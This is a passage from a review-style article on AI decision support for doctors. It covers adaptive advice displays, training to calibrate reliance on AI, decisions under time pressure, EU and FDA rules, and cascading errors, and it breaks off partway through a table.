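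In both experiments, participants given the policy for accuracy did better than those who saw a recommendation and explanation every time, whether their need for cognition was low or high (p = 0.01 and p = 0.0003, respectively, in the smaller experiment). In the larger experiment, they also did better than those who always saw an explanation alone and those who got random help. Complementarity appeared in the smaller experiment among participants with high need for cognition, who scored 75%, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI. In the larger experiment, it appeared among those with low need for cognition, who scored 77%, compared with the AI's 73.3%.

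The policy's measure of "AI uncertainty" was whether the recommendation was right or wrong, which is information no hospital could give it. It mostly showed the recommendation when it was right and withheld it when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The display rule in Swaroop and colleagues' alien task had much the same advantage.

Even with this advantage, people missed many right answers. A participant who accepted every correct recommendation and got 59% of the other questions right would have scored about 88% in the smaller experiment. Actual scores were lower partly because the policy sometimes showed an explanation without the recommendation.

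It is also unclear how much the information about the user contributed. The accuracy policies for people with low and high need for cognition did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). A single rule that showed everyone the correct recommendations and hid the wrong ones might have done just as well, but neither experiment tested such a rule.

### Rewarding accuracy or learning

A display that improves today's decision may teach the doctor little. Buçinca and colleagues therefore used a reward that could combine both goals:

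reward = (1 − λ) × right now + λ × right later without help

Each part of the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the doctor with the weak record is right 64% of the time when she sees both advice and an explanation, but only 55% of the time on later cases without help. With the explanation alone, she is right 58% of the time now and 65% later. If λ is 0, the policy shows her both. If λ is 0.5, the average rewards are 0.595 with both and 0.615 with the explanation alone, so the policy shows only the explanation. The choice changes at λ = 0.375.

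Buçinca and colleagues' policies differed in a similar way. For people with low need for cognition, the accuracy policy more often showed full recommendations or nothing, while the learning policy favoured explanations alone. The learning policy also did not depend on whether the AI was right. The researchers suggest this was because they had paired every wrong recommendation with a true fact about exercise, which people could still learn. In a hospital, wrong advice might come with a false explanation, and the doctor could learn something untrue.

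The learning policy was less successful than the accuracy policy. In the smaller experiment, people with low need for cognition did better on later questions, answered without help, if they had used the learning policy rather than the accuracy policy (p = 0.02). But they did no better than people who had seen a recommendation and explanation every time. In the larger experiment, learning did not differ significantly overall across the six displays.

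Part of the difficulty was that, when collecting the training data, the researchers tested each factor with only one question after each round of help, so every learning reward depended on a single answer. The larger experiment also gave participants fewer assisted questions to learn from. A typical session lasted 14 minutes, which was hardly long enough to develop a lasting skill.

In the larger experiment, people with low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from full recommendations, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong (p = 0.04 for both). Hiding the recommendation may have made little difference, because an explanation in favor of running still indicated the set that included running.

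The choice of λ is partly ethical. In the invented example, showing only the explanation causes six more errors per 100 patients now in return for better decisions later. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users, not managers, should set the system's goals. But today's patients also have an interest in that choice, because they would bear the extra errors.

### Does help now change later decisions?

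The three designs make different assumptions about this.

| | Akash and colleagues | Bhatt and colleagues | Buçinca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | 196 earlier users | The user herself | 142 earlier users |
| What the system tracks about the user | Trust and workload | Errors with each kind of help | Knowledge, recent accuracy and need for cognition |
| Effect of help on later decisions | Through trust and workload | Assumed to be none | Considered only by the learning policy |

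Bhatt and colleagues assume that a user's chance of error with a given kind of help stays the same for similar cases. But their interface showed users after each case whether the help had been right so that users could learn when to rely on it, and any such learning would change their error rates. Swaroop and colleagues' alien task also suggests that earlier displays can affect how carefully people check later advice.

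Buçinca and colleagues cite such effects as a reason to prefer full reinforcement learning to a bandit. But they set γ to 0 for the accuracy policy, so it ignored later cases just as a bandit does. Only the learning policy looked ahead, with γ at 0.99, and its results were inconsistent. Their experiments therefore support choosing help according to the state, but do not show that planning ahead improves decisions. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) models assistance as a series of decisions by both the user and the assistant, so each can respond to the other.

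### How much data a policy needs

Buçinca and colleagues had 3,408 decisions to compare four displays in 64 states, or about 13 decisions for each combination, and only about seven when the AI was wrong. That was enough to show that hiding wrong advice helps, because the effect is large. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. To distinguish a display with which doctors are right 64% of the time from one with which they are right 58%, a hospital would need roughly 1,000 cases with each display, all in the same state. One doctor would rarely see that many, so the hospital would have to combine records from many doctors and give up some of the personalisation.

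Ordinary hospital records could also mislead the program. If every doctor has always seen the same display, the records contain no evidence about the others. If doctors open explanations mainly for hard cases, explanations will appear to cause errors. Buçinca and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning help at random, but a hospital running such a trial would need to show that every display was safe enough for patients.

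### Checking a display that differs between doctors

A reviewer can read a policy with 64 states line by line. When Buçinca and colleagues inspected theirs, they noticed that it often offered the button to people with low need for cognition when the AI was wrong. These people pressed it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering it to them was almost the same as giving no advice. Modiste is harder to review because it can change after every case. Bhatt and colleagues published the final policies of ten participants, and all ten were different, so a hospital would have no single version to approve.

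Differences between screens could also confuse colleagues. Two doctors discussing the same patient may not realise that only one of them saw the AI's advice. If the doctors missed an embolism, an investigator would have to reconstruct what each saw, so the system would need to save the state, display and policy version for every case.

A policy can also raise average accuracy while making some doctors less accurate. To detect this, a hospital could use a fixed display for a random tenth of cases and compare the results for different groups of doctors, although getting a clear answer for small groups would take a long time. These checks require detailed records of each doctor's skill and habits. Buçinca and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to treat workers unfairly, and recommend letting users decide what the system tracks. But withholding information makes it harder to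 check whether the policy works well for the doctors who withhold it.

These checks matter for regulation too. In an article by Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), Buçinca notes that laws such as the European Union's AI Act call for human oversight of high-stakes systems, assuming that a person will reduce errors. Her results suggest that whether a person does so depends on the display. A regulator who inspected only the AI model would not know what a particular doctor had seen.

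### From exercise plans to patients

Buçinca and colleagues expect their findings to apply to experts, because an earlier study found that experts used AI advice much as online participants did. The dermatologists described earlier give a reason to doubt this, because they seldom followed the AI and so had little to gain from a policy that mainly hides wrong advice.

The task was also much simpler than a diagnosis. Every question had two options and a known answer, and one of four factors determined that answer. A doctor may have a dozen possible diagnoses, missing test results and a patient whose condition is changing. A hospital could reuse the method, but it would need new states, new training data and a different reward. Buçinca and colleagues penalized every wrong answer equally, while Akash and colleagues penalized an injury more heavily than an unnecessary search in heavy armour. A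 policy for chest pain would also need unequal penalties, because a missed embolism is worse than an unneeded scan.

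## Training users to read confidence and explanations

Training is meant to help doctors make better use of whatever the screen shows, whereas adaptive displays change the screen to suit each doctor. Training could also spare a hospital some of the difficulties of adaptive displays, because every doctor could use the same screen and no program would have to estimate a doctor's trust during a shift. The term "AI training" can refer to at least four different things.

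| What the doctor learns | Example | What should change | Who may need it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI works | It reads the scan but not the patient's notes | She knows which evidence the AI lacks | Novices |
| What its confidence figures mean | Of 100 past cases marked 80%, 80 were right | She gives more weight to 95% than to 60% | Experts who are new to this AI |
| Where it fails | It often misses clots in pregnant patients | She checks the advice most closely in those cases | Users who overrely |
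| How sure she should be of herself | When she feels 90% sure, she is right 70% of the time | She overrules the AI only with good reason | Experts who rarely change their answers, and novices who give in too easily |

The last column is a reasoned guess, since the experiments below gave everyone in a group the same training. Matching the course to the doctor could save time and help hold attention, because a specialist who sits through an hour on blood clots may stop listening before the part about the AI's weaknesses. A short test, perhaps with probe questions, could show which part each doctor needs.

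Telling people what a display means may not be enough. The hospital staff in Rollwagen and colleagues' study misread the uncertainty band despite a note explaining it. Practice on cases with known answers would at least show the instructor who has misunderstood.

### Practising with failures

An early test of such practice comes from process control, where an operator watches an automated system and steps in when something goes wrong. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analysed results from 23. When a fault occurred, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the cause and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by opening readings of tank levels and gas flows.

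The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the others. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled most faults correctly but missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
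|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The percentages come from only about ten people in each group, but the difference at the first missed fault is large. It had almost disappeared by the second, apparently because the other group had learned the same lesson from one real failure. In a hospital, that first failure would involve a patient, which is a good reason to let doctors experience one in training.

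The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with similar rates in both groups. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed the wrong advice. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by their laboratory that found the opposite pattern. People who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was on.

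A doctor who has practised with missed clots may still accept a false alarm, so a course would need an example of each main kind of failure. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that only 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in another 2008 experiment, by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, on essentially the same task. Participants who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. The gap between 21% and 74% shows how much such rates vary between experiments, so neither figure predicts how many doctors would make the same mistake.

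More checking would not prevent every error, since one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to disprove it. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways people come to follow wrong advice: they check too little, they see the contrary evidence but discount it, or they look at it without taking it in. A rule such as "always open the blood results" addresses only the first. To address the second, doctors would need practice with cases where the AI and the blood results conflict, and would have to explain which one they believe.

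*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes more pessimistically that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The spacecraft experiment doesn't contradict this, since 18% of the trained students still overlooked a missed fault and most followed the wrong diagnosis. But a course that only makes such errors rarer could still be worthwhile, depending on how long it takes and whether it also makes doctors reject good advice.

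### Learning how sure to be of oneself

A doctor can understand the AI perfectly and still rely on it poorly because she misjudges her own accuracy. If she feels 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time, she will overrule an AI that is 80% likely to be right. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the field, reports that people systematically lack the self-knowledge they need to delegate well.

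Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to train this kind of self-knowledge with the familiar task of predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. They first compared three exercises with 241 online participants, who worked without any AI:

- **Think the opposite:** before stating their confidence, people named the facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
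- **Bet:** people staked up to 10 coins on each answer, with 200 coins worth $1.
- **Feedback:** people judged 20 extra cases and learned after each whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

All three exercises made answers more accurate than having no exercise. Feedback and thinking of the opposite also improved calibration, but betting did not. Participants found thinking of the opposite more demanding, and Ma and colleagues consider it unsuitable for quick decisions, but a hospital could still use it in a training session. People who had no exercise were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the two better-calibrated groups did. Asking doctors whether they need this training is therefore unlikely to identify those who do.

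The researchers then tested feedback with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed calibrated confidence. Of 117 new participants, 57 went through the feedback session first. They were better calibrated than the rest, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the more confident answer, whether their own or the AI's. Underreliance fell, but overreliance did not change significantly.

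Final accuracy also rose, though much of the gain came before participants saw the AI's advice. The trained participants' first answers were right 78% of the time, and the advice did not significantly improve on that. They had judged 20 more cases with answers provided than the other participants had, so they may have become better at the task through practice. Practice cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two exercises raised accuracy in the earlier experiment without providing any answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that thinking about their confidence also makes people think harder about the case. In cases where participants initially disagreed with the AI, the training made no significant difference to accuracy, so there is little evidence that it made them better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

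Better calibration can even make people's decisions worse. When the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, trained participants made more errors than untrained ones. Even a well-calibrated AI, such as the Varied system described earlier, produces many such cases, which made up 7 of the 20 in this experiment. Siding with the more confident party is sensible when nothing else is known, but a doctor who can examine the patient has more information than the two confidence levels.

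Twenty cases also give people little evidence about how well their confidence matches their accuracy. The feedback chart sorted the cases into five levels of confidence, an average of four per level. Someone who is right 80% of the time at one level would get all four right about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and would then look underconfident on the chart. A hospital with an archive of old scans could offer many more cases.

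### Guidance on what people and the AI do well

Training can teach users what people and the AI are each capable of. In a preregistered experiment, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025, *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*) combined this guidance with displays of the AI's uncertainty. Compared with showing only the AI's recommendation, adding the uncertainty displays without guidance improved neither joint performance nor people's understanding of the AI. With both the displays and the guidance, people were significantly better at keeping correct answers when the AI gave wrong advice, and joint performance improved to some extent.

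The guidance may have helped people judge whether they were likely to do better than the AI, which the AI's confidence doesn't show. A doctor who has learned that people outperform the AI on blurred scans but do worse on faint patterns in blood tests has a reason to choose her own judgment or the AI's in each case. However, people would also keep more of their correct answers if they became more sceptical of the AI in general, so the modest gain in joint performance is more useful to a designer than the increase in correct answers kept. Schäfer and colleagues' exploratory analyses suggest that the difficulty and type of case influenced performance, rather than people's skill with numbers or their need for cognition. If so, a course should include varied cases and need not sort doctors by a personality questionnaire.

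### Asking doctors to judge the AI

Reminding doctors to question the AI's advice takes less effort than giving them a course. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested such a reminder with 20 physicians in Japan, most of them early in their careers. Each read 20 written cases based on real patients, with a list of 10 possible diagnoses from an AI that had questioned the patient by tablet. The list included the correct diagnosis in half the cases. Physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses of their own. Ten of them also had to say for each case whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list.

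The prompt did not help. Physicians who received it found the correct diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others (p = 0.27). With so few physicians, the true effect could be anywhere from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13, but the 15-point gain that Sakamoto and colleagues had planned to detect is unlikely.

The prompted physicians' diagnostic accuracy was 54.5% when they judged the AI's list correctly and 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that more precise judgements of the AI might therefore improve diagnosis, but the two sets of cases were very different.

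| Physician's judgement of the list | Correct diagnosis on the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87 | 36 | 123 |
| Wrong | 13 | 64 | 77 |

The list included the correct diagnosis in 71% of the cases where the physician judged it correctly, compared with 17% of the cases where she misjudged it. If physicians found the diagnosis 73% of the time when it was on the list and 10% of the time when it was not, and their judgement of the list made no difference, their accuracy would be (87 × 0.73 + 36 × 0.10) / 123, or about 55%, in the correctly judged cases and about 21% in the misjudged ones. These invented rates reproduce the whole gap. The researchers adjusted for how common and how typical each disease was, and for the physician's sex and years of practice, but not for whether the list included the correct diagnosis.

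Cause and effect could also be reversed, with diagnostic skill producing the correct judgement. A physician who has already recognised appendicitis can easily see whether it is on the list. Neither explanation depends on the prompt having any effect. Testing the prompt requires comparing physicians who received it with those who did not, and that comparison showed no benefit.

The table also suggests why the prompt failed. Physicians said the correct diagnosis was on the list in 151 of 200 cases (87 + 64), but it was there in only 100. The question made them form an opinion of the AI without giving them any information to base it on. Sakamoto and colleagues plan to tell physicians the AI's accuracy in advance next time, and to add alerts like those in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment.

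### How long training lasts

In the spacecraft and income experiments, people applied their training within hours of receiving it. A hospital needs the effect to last for months, and the little evidence on whether it lasts is discouraging. In an experiment on another fault-diagnosis system, operators returned a week after training for a three-hour test. Those who had trained on an aid that missed faults began the test with a different level of trust from those whose aid had misdiagnosed faults, but this difference disappeared during the test. Operators who had trained with missed faults were again poorly prepared for a wrong diagnosis.

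Some of this fading is desirable, since people should revise their trust as they gain experience with the real system. But doctors who use a reliable AI get few reminders that it can fail. If it misses a clot once in 500 scans, a doctor may work for months without seeing an error. Short refresher sessions with known errors would remind doctors that the AI can be wrong, much as planted images remind airport screeners that threats do occur.

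Updating the model causes a different problem, because what the doctor remembers about its errors may no longer be true. Suppose she has learned that the AI misses clots in pregnant patients. The next version corrects this but does worse on patients with metal implants. She will now reject good advice about the first group and accept bad advice about the second. She may be slow to notice, since Manzey and colleagues found that failures affect people's reliance on an aid more strongly than good performance does. The update would not affect her knowledge of her own accuracy or her habit of checking the blood results. The hospital could refresh the rest of her knowledge by running both versions on the same old cases and showing doctors the ones where the answers differ.

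### What EU law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The developer must design the system so that these people can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

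The Act sets no syllabus or pass mark, so a hospital could try to meet the duty with a lecture on automation bias. But a warning alone left most students in the spacecraft experiment unprepared for the first missed fault, and brief training failed to prevent harm from wrong advice in a study of nurses discussed later. A trust questionnaire would not show whether the lecture had worked. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, criticise researchers for using such ratings without evidence of how well the AI performs. A hospital would learn more from a simulated shift in which the AI is sometimes wrong, provided it counted both the errors doctors caught and the good advice they rejected.

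## Decisions under time pressure

A doctor who has learned to check the AI's advice still needs time to do it. Work is time-critical when delay itself makes the outcome worse, which can happen in different ways. A bleeding patient loses more blood every second. An air traffic controller's delay may do no harm until two aircraft come too close. A dispatcher who spends an extra 15 seconds on each of 40 queued calls keeps the last caller waiting almost 10 minutes longer.

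Reading the display is part of this delay, so an explanation has a cost even when it is accurate and helps the doctor decide.

### When an explanation is worth the wait

Suppose a doctor needs 60 seconds to decide whether an injured patient needs a blood transfusion. An explanation takes another 15 seconds to read and raises the share of right decisions from 74% to 80%. Suppose also that every 100 wrong decisions cause 10 deaths. These figures are invented. The explanation is worth showing when:

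gain in accuracy × harm of a wrong decision > reading time × harm of one second's delay

For every 100 patients, the explanation prevents 6 wrong decisions and therefore 0.6 deaths. It delays the decision by 15 seconds, so it prevents 0.04 deaths per second of delay, or 2.4 per minute. If delay causes deaths at a higher rate than that, the doctor should get the advice without the explanation.

An adaptive display could improve on this by explaining only some of the advice. Suppose 4 of the 6 corrected decisions fall among the 20 cases where the AI's confidence is lowest.

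| Cases that get an explanation | Wrong decisions prevented | Gain in accuracy in those cases | Break-even harm per second (deaths per 100 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 6 | 6 points | 0.04 |
| The 20 doubtful ones | 4 | 20 points | 0.13 |
| The other 80 | 2 | 2.5 points | 0.02 |

Explaining only the doubtful cases keeps two thirds of the benefit of explaining every case and takes a fifth of the reading time. It is still worthwhile when patients are getting worse about three times as fast.

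The calculation assumes that each second of delay does the same harm and that the doctor can take 75 seconds instead of 60. If she has only 60 seconds, reading the explanation takes a quarter of the time she would have spent on the patient, and the gain in accuracy could disappear. But if she reads it while a nurse fetches the blood, it may add no delay.

The delay may also bring no benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the most persuasive explanations made people respond much more slowly but did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers started timing only after the explanation had finished appearing word by word, so the full delay was longer than they measured.

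### Faster decisions and more overreliance

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) used the alien-treatment task described earlier to test how a deadline changes people's use of advice. In the second of their two experiments, 316 online participants treated aliens for 20 minutes. Some worked without a clock, while others saw one countdown for the whole shift and another that gave them 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time ran out. They could still answer after the 60 seconds had passed.

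| Display | Clock | Average score | Seconds per case | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 66% | 86 | |
| | Yes | 51% | 44 | |
| AI-first | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Human-first | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, the AI-first and human-first displays did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. Under time pressure, people were faster with the AI-first display but overrelied more, meaning they followed a larger share of the wrong or second-best recommendations. Their scores stayed about the same. Overreliance could rise by 18 points without much effect on the score because only 40% of the recommendations were wrong or second-best, and a second-best medicine still earned half marks. A hospital patient who gets the second-best drug may not do half as well as one who gets the best.

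At these speeds, a participant under time pressure would treat about 29 aliens per shift in the AI-first order and 22 in the human-first order. AI-first is therefore the better choice when patients are queuing and would otherwise go untreated. There is less reason to prefer it when the doctor has one patient who can safely wait 14 seconds, although the two-point difference in scores is too small to favour the human-first order either.

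Time pressure hurt people without AI most, lowering their average score by 15 points. AI advice may therefore be most valuable under time pressure, when people are also least likely to check it.

The first experiment gave less clear results. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. They were faster in the AI-first order in both kinds of block, and the clock raised their overreliance only from 51% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people kept up the same pace after the clock disappeared, which would have made the two kinds of block harder to compare. Doctors may likewise keep hurrying after a rush has passed, and a display that adapted only to the current number of patients would not account for this.

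### Overreliers against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues then divided the participants in the second experiment into overreliers and everyone else, and looked at those who had worked under time pressure with a random mixture of displays. On hard cases, the overreliers scored 55% in the AI-first order and 70% in the human-first order, but they were slower in the human-first order. Everyone else scored about the same in both orders and was faster in the AI-first order. The same was true of the overreliers on easy cases.

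This suggests that, to save time, a display should ask the doctor for her own answer first only if she tends to overrely on the AI and the case is hard. But the evidence comes from about two dozen people who overrelied, and the researchers looked for the pattern after collecting the data. Their later experiment, described above, tested a different rule.

A hospital that wants to identify people who overrely on AI may need to test them under time pressure. In the first experiment, people's overreliance in the opening block predicted their later overreliance if that block was timed, but not if it was untimed. The groups were small (59 and 41 people), so the lack of prediction from the untimed block is only weak evidence that untimed tests fail. It is still a reason to be careful with probe questions asked only in untimed training sessions.

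Withholding advice on some cases could also increase overreliance on the advice that is shown. Without time pressure, people who saw AI-first advice on only some cases overrelied on it more than people who saw it every time. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. They did not find it under time pressure, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

### Staying with the first answer

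Time pressure does not always make people rely more on an AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite two experiments that appear to disagree. Rastogi and colleagues showed people the AI's prediction first, and found that those with more time moved further away from it when it conflicted with their own knowledge. Cao and colleagues showed people the AI's advice after they had made a first decision, and found that those with less time to revise that decision usually relied on the AI less.

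Both results make sense if people short of time stay close to whichever answer came first. Display order would then matter more as time runs out. The alien task results fit this only partly, because overreliance also rose slightly in the human-first order.

Cao and colleagues' result is also a reason for caution about *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of reliance. Its validation experiment compared 20 people who had one hour for a coding task with 20 who had four. The researchers expected a valid measure to give the one-hour group higher scores. They cite earlier studies, including work by Rosbach and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues from 2025, as robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. Time pressure may have that effect when people choose how much of a task to hand over, but not when they have already committed to an answer.

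Taking more time does not guarantee that people check the AI's advice better. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong advice more often. One possible reason is that being unsure makes people both deliberate longer and defer to the AI.

### An experiment with trauma clinicians

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians who, unlike the participants in the experiments above, were trained to decide quickly. They came from six US health systems, and 20 worked in surgery, 10 in emergency medicine and 5 in critical care. Each heard 12 reports based on real cases of injured children, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, followed by a 30-second countdown to answer.

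In three cases, the clinicians had no AI. In another three, a screen collected the findings as the clinicians heard them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the same screen also showed a risk level and a recommendation for each decision once the report had ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made 9 of its 12 recommendations correct. They excluded one clinician's decisions because of technical problems, which left 816 decisions for analysis.

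| Help | Odds of a right decision, compared with no AI | Right, if the final answer came during the report | Right, if it came afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 56% | 55% |
| Collected information | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) | 64% | 68% |

Multiplying the odds of being right by 1.80 would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. Only the screen with recommendations was significantly better than no AI, and it was not significantly better than the information alone. Neither screen slowed clinicians' first or final answers.

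The recommendations may have contributed less than this result suggests. In 134 of the 408 decisions with that screen, the clinician had answered and moved on before any recommendation appeared. Of the answers clinicians settled on while the report was still playing, 64% were right with that screen and 55% with the information-only screen, although the two screens were identical until then. Some of this gap arises because the 64% figure leaves out early wrong answers that clinicians corrected after seeing the recommendation. But the researchers recorded only 15 switches from a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation, too few to explain the whole gap, and chance may account for the rest.

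The clinicians' accuracy also did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect recommendations. They may have resisted bad advice, or they may have paid little attention to any of the advice. They gave about half of their first answers after receiving only the ambulance report and the first vital signs, before the physical examination findings. They changed an answer in only 11% of decisions.

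In comments afterwards, 18 clinicians said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because it made them stop and think. A surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting". Several who ignored the advice thought it lacked nuance or did not trust it without knowing how the developers had trained the system. Others worried about the legal consequences of overruling it, and a surgical resident expected to be more afraid of doing so in a real emergency.

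Clinicians had fewer concerns about the collected information, which one resident called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that such a summary can mislead too, by drawing attention to the wrong finding or leaving one out. They suggest also listing what the team has not yet measured.

The experiment was closer to an emergency than the alien task was, but the clinicians worked alone at a computer and no patient was at risk. They ran out of time in only 8 of the 816 decisions, so the pressure may have been mild for people used to resuscitation rooms.

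### Which measures fit a deadline

Many of the adaptive measures in earlier sections take time that an emergency doctor may not have. The pauses of 10 to 15 seconds in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment would take up to a quarter of a 60-second decision, and participants in that experiment lost nothing by waiting. Asking for a trust rating after each case would also interrupt an emergency, and probe questions have to be asked before the emergency.

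| Alternative | Time it takes during the decision | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A short cue now, with detail later | A few seconds | The doctor may obey the cue without knowing the reason |
| An explanation prepared before the event | Little or none | The patient's condition may have changed |
| No advice when the AI is unsure | None for reading | The doctor gets no help with some hard cases |

In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, a one-sentence warning led people to inspect more of the road themselves, which gives some support for short cues. In the trauma case, the cue could be "transfusion: unsure, blood pressure reading missing". The doctor could read the full reasons once the patient is stable. That is too late to change the first decision, but it can still lead her to correct the treatment or learn where the AI fails.

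The wording should make clear what the cue means for treatment. When Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed physicians about early designs, some found a risk level hard to interpret by itself and wanted to know whether the system recommended the procedure. Even a short figure takes longer to use when the doctor has to work out what it implies for treatment.

An AI that reads scans can finish its analysis and prepare an explanation before the radiologist opens the image. In a resuscitation, the AI receives most of the information at the same time as the team or later. Early advice could stop the team from preparing the wrong treatment but would rest on less information. Waiting would make the advice more accurate, but many of the trauma clinicians had already decided by the time it came.

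Some explanation can still come early. A global explanation, such as a note that the system is less accurate in small children, does not depend on the patient, so doctors can learn it in training. If an ambulance calls ahead, the display can show the AI's prediction and which finding would change it before the patient arrives, so that only the details that depend on the examination have to wait.

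Mastrianni and colleagues also suggest that the AI could help the doctor decide whether to wait for a pending scan by estimating how likely the scan is to change the recommendation, how long it will take and how the patient may deteriorate meanwhile. This is the same comparison as in the transfusion example, with a test in place of an explanation. They did not test the idea, and a poor estimate could cause a harmful delay.

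Hiding doubtful advice saves the time it takes to read it, and it helped people who over-rely on AI in Swaroop and colleagues' later experiment. However, people without AI did much worse under time pressure in the earlier one, and a doctor would be in the same position if the AI often withheld advice. She also cannot tell from a blank screen whether the AI is unsure, still calculating or broken. Showing the word "unsure" would make this clear and take almost no time to read.

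### How the FDA treats time-critical software

In the United States, the time available to review advice also affects regulation. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued on January 29, 2026, explains how the agency interprets the law's four criteria for this exclusion. Under the fourth, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

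In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. Hospitals may still use such software, but it remains a device under FDA oversight even if its developer adds an explanation. The exclusion from device rules assumes that a doctor will catch the software's mistakes, and a full explanation does not help her do that if she has no time to read it.

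An alert for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. So is software that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on similar software that predicts the risk over a longer period. The chest-pain display described at the start would probably be a device too, because it suggests one diagnosis for a patient who may need urgent treatment. Software that analyses a scan is a device regardless of how much time the doctor has.

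Law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. FDA officials said at a public meeting in March, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth criterion. That criterion depends on whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation.

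The officials also said that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people cannot adequately consider other information. Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment supports this when the advice comes first, but their first experiment and Cao and colleagues' results show that the effect varies. The FDA's rule does not depend entirely on that claim, because a doctor who does not tend to defer to machines still cannot review reasons that take 90 seconds to read if she has only 60.

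For software that is not time-critical, the FDA recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, which resembles showing a short cue first and detail later. The agency may ask a developer for usability tests but does not specify what they should show. A direct test would measure how long clinicians take to find a planted error in the software's reasons and compare that with the time they have at work. With an adaptive display, the developer would have to repeat the test for each version a clinician might see.

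## Cascading errors and whether adaptation reduces them

A cascading error is one that makes later errors more likely. It can spread within a case, across cases or across people. A doctor in a hurry may accept a wrong diagnosis, notice the mistake a few minutes later and do no harm, but the mistake matters more if it makes her next decisions worse.

Suppose the AI suggests a pulmonary embolism when the patient really has a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery.

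| Route | How the error spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a case | A wrong first step steers later ones | The doctor gives a blood thinner, which worsens the bleeding. She then reads the falling blood pressure as a sign of a larger clot. |
| Across cases | An error changes trust, and so later reliance | After learning of the mistake, she rejects the AI's correct advice about her next patient. |
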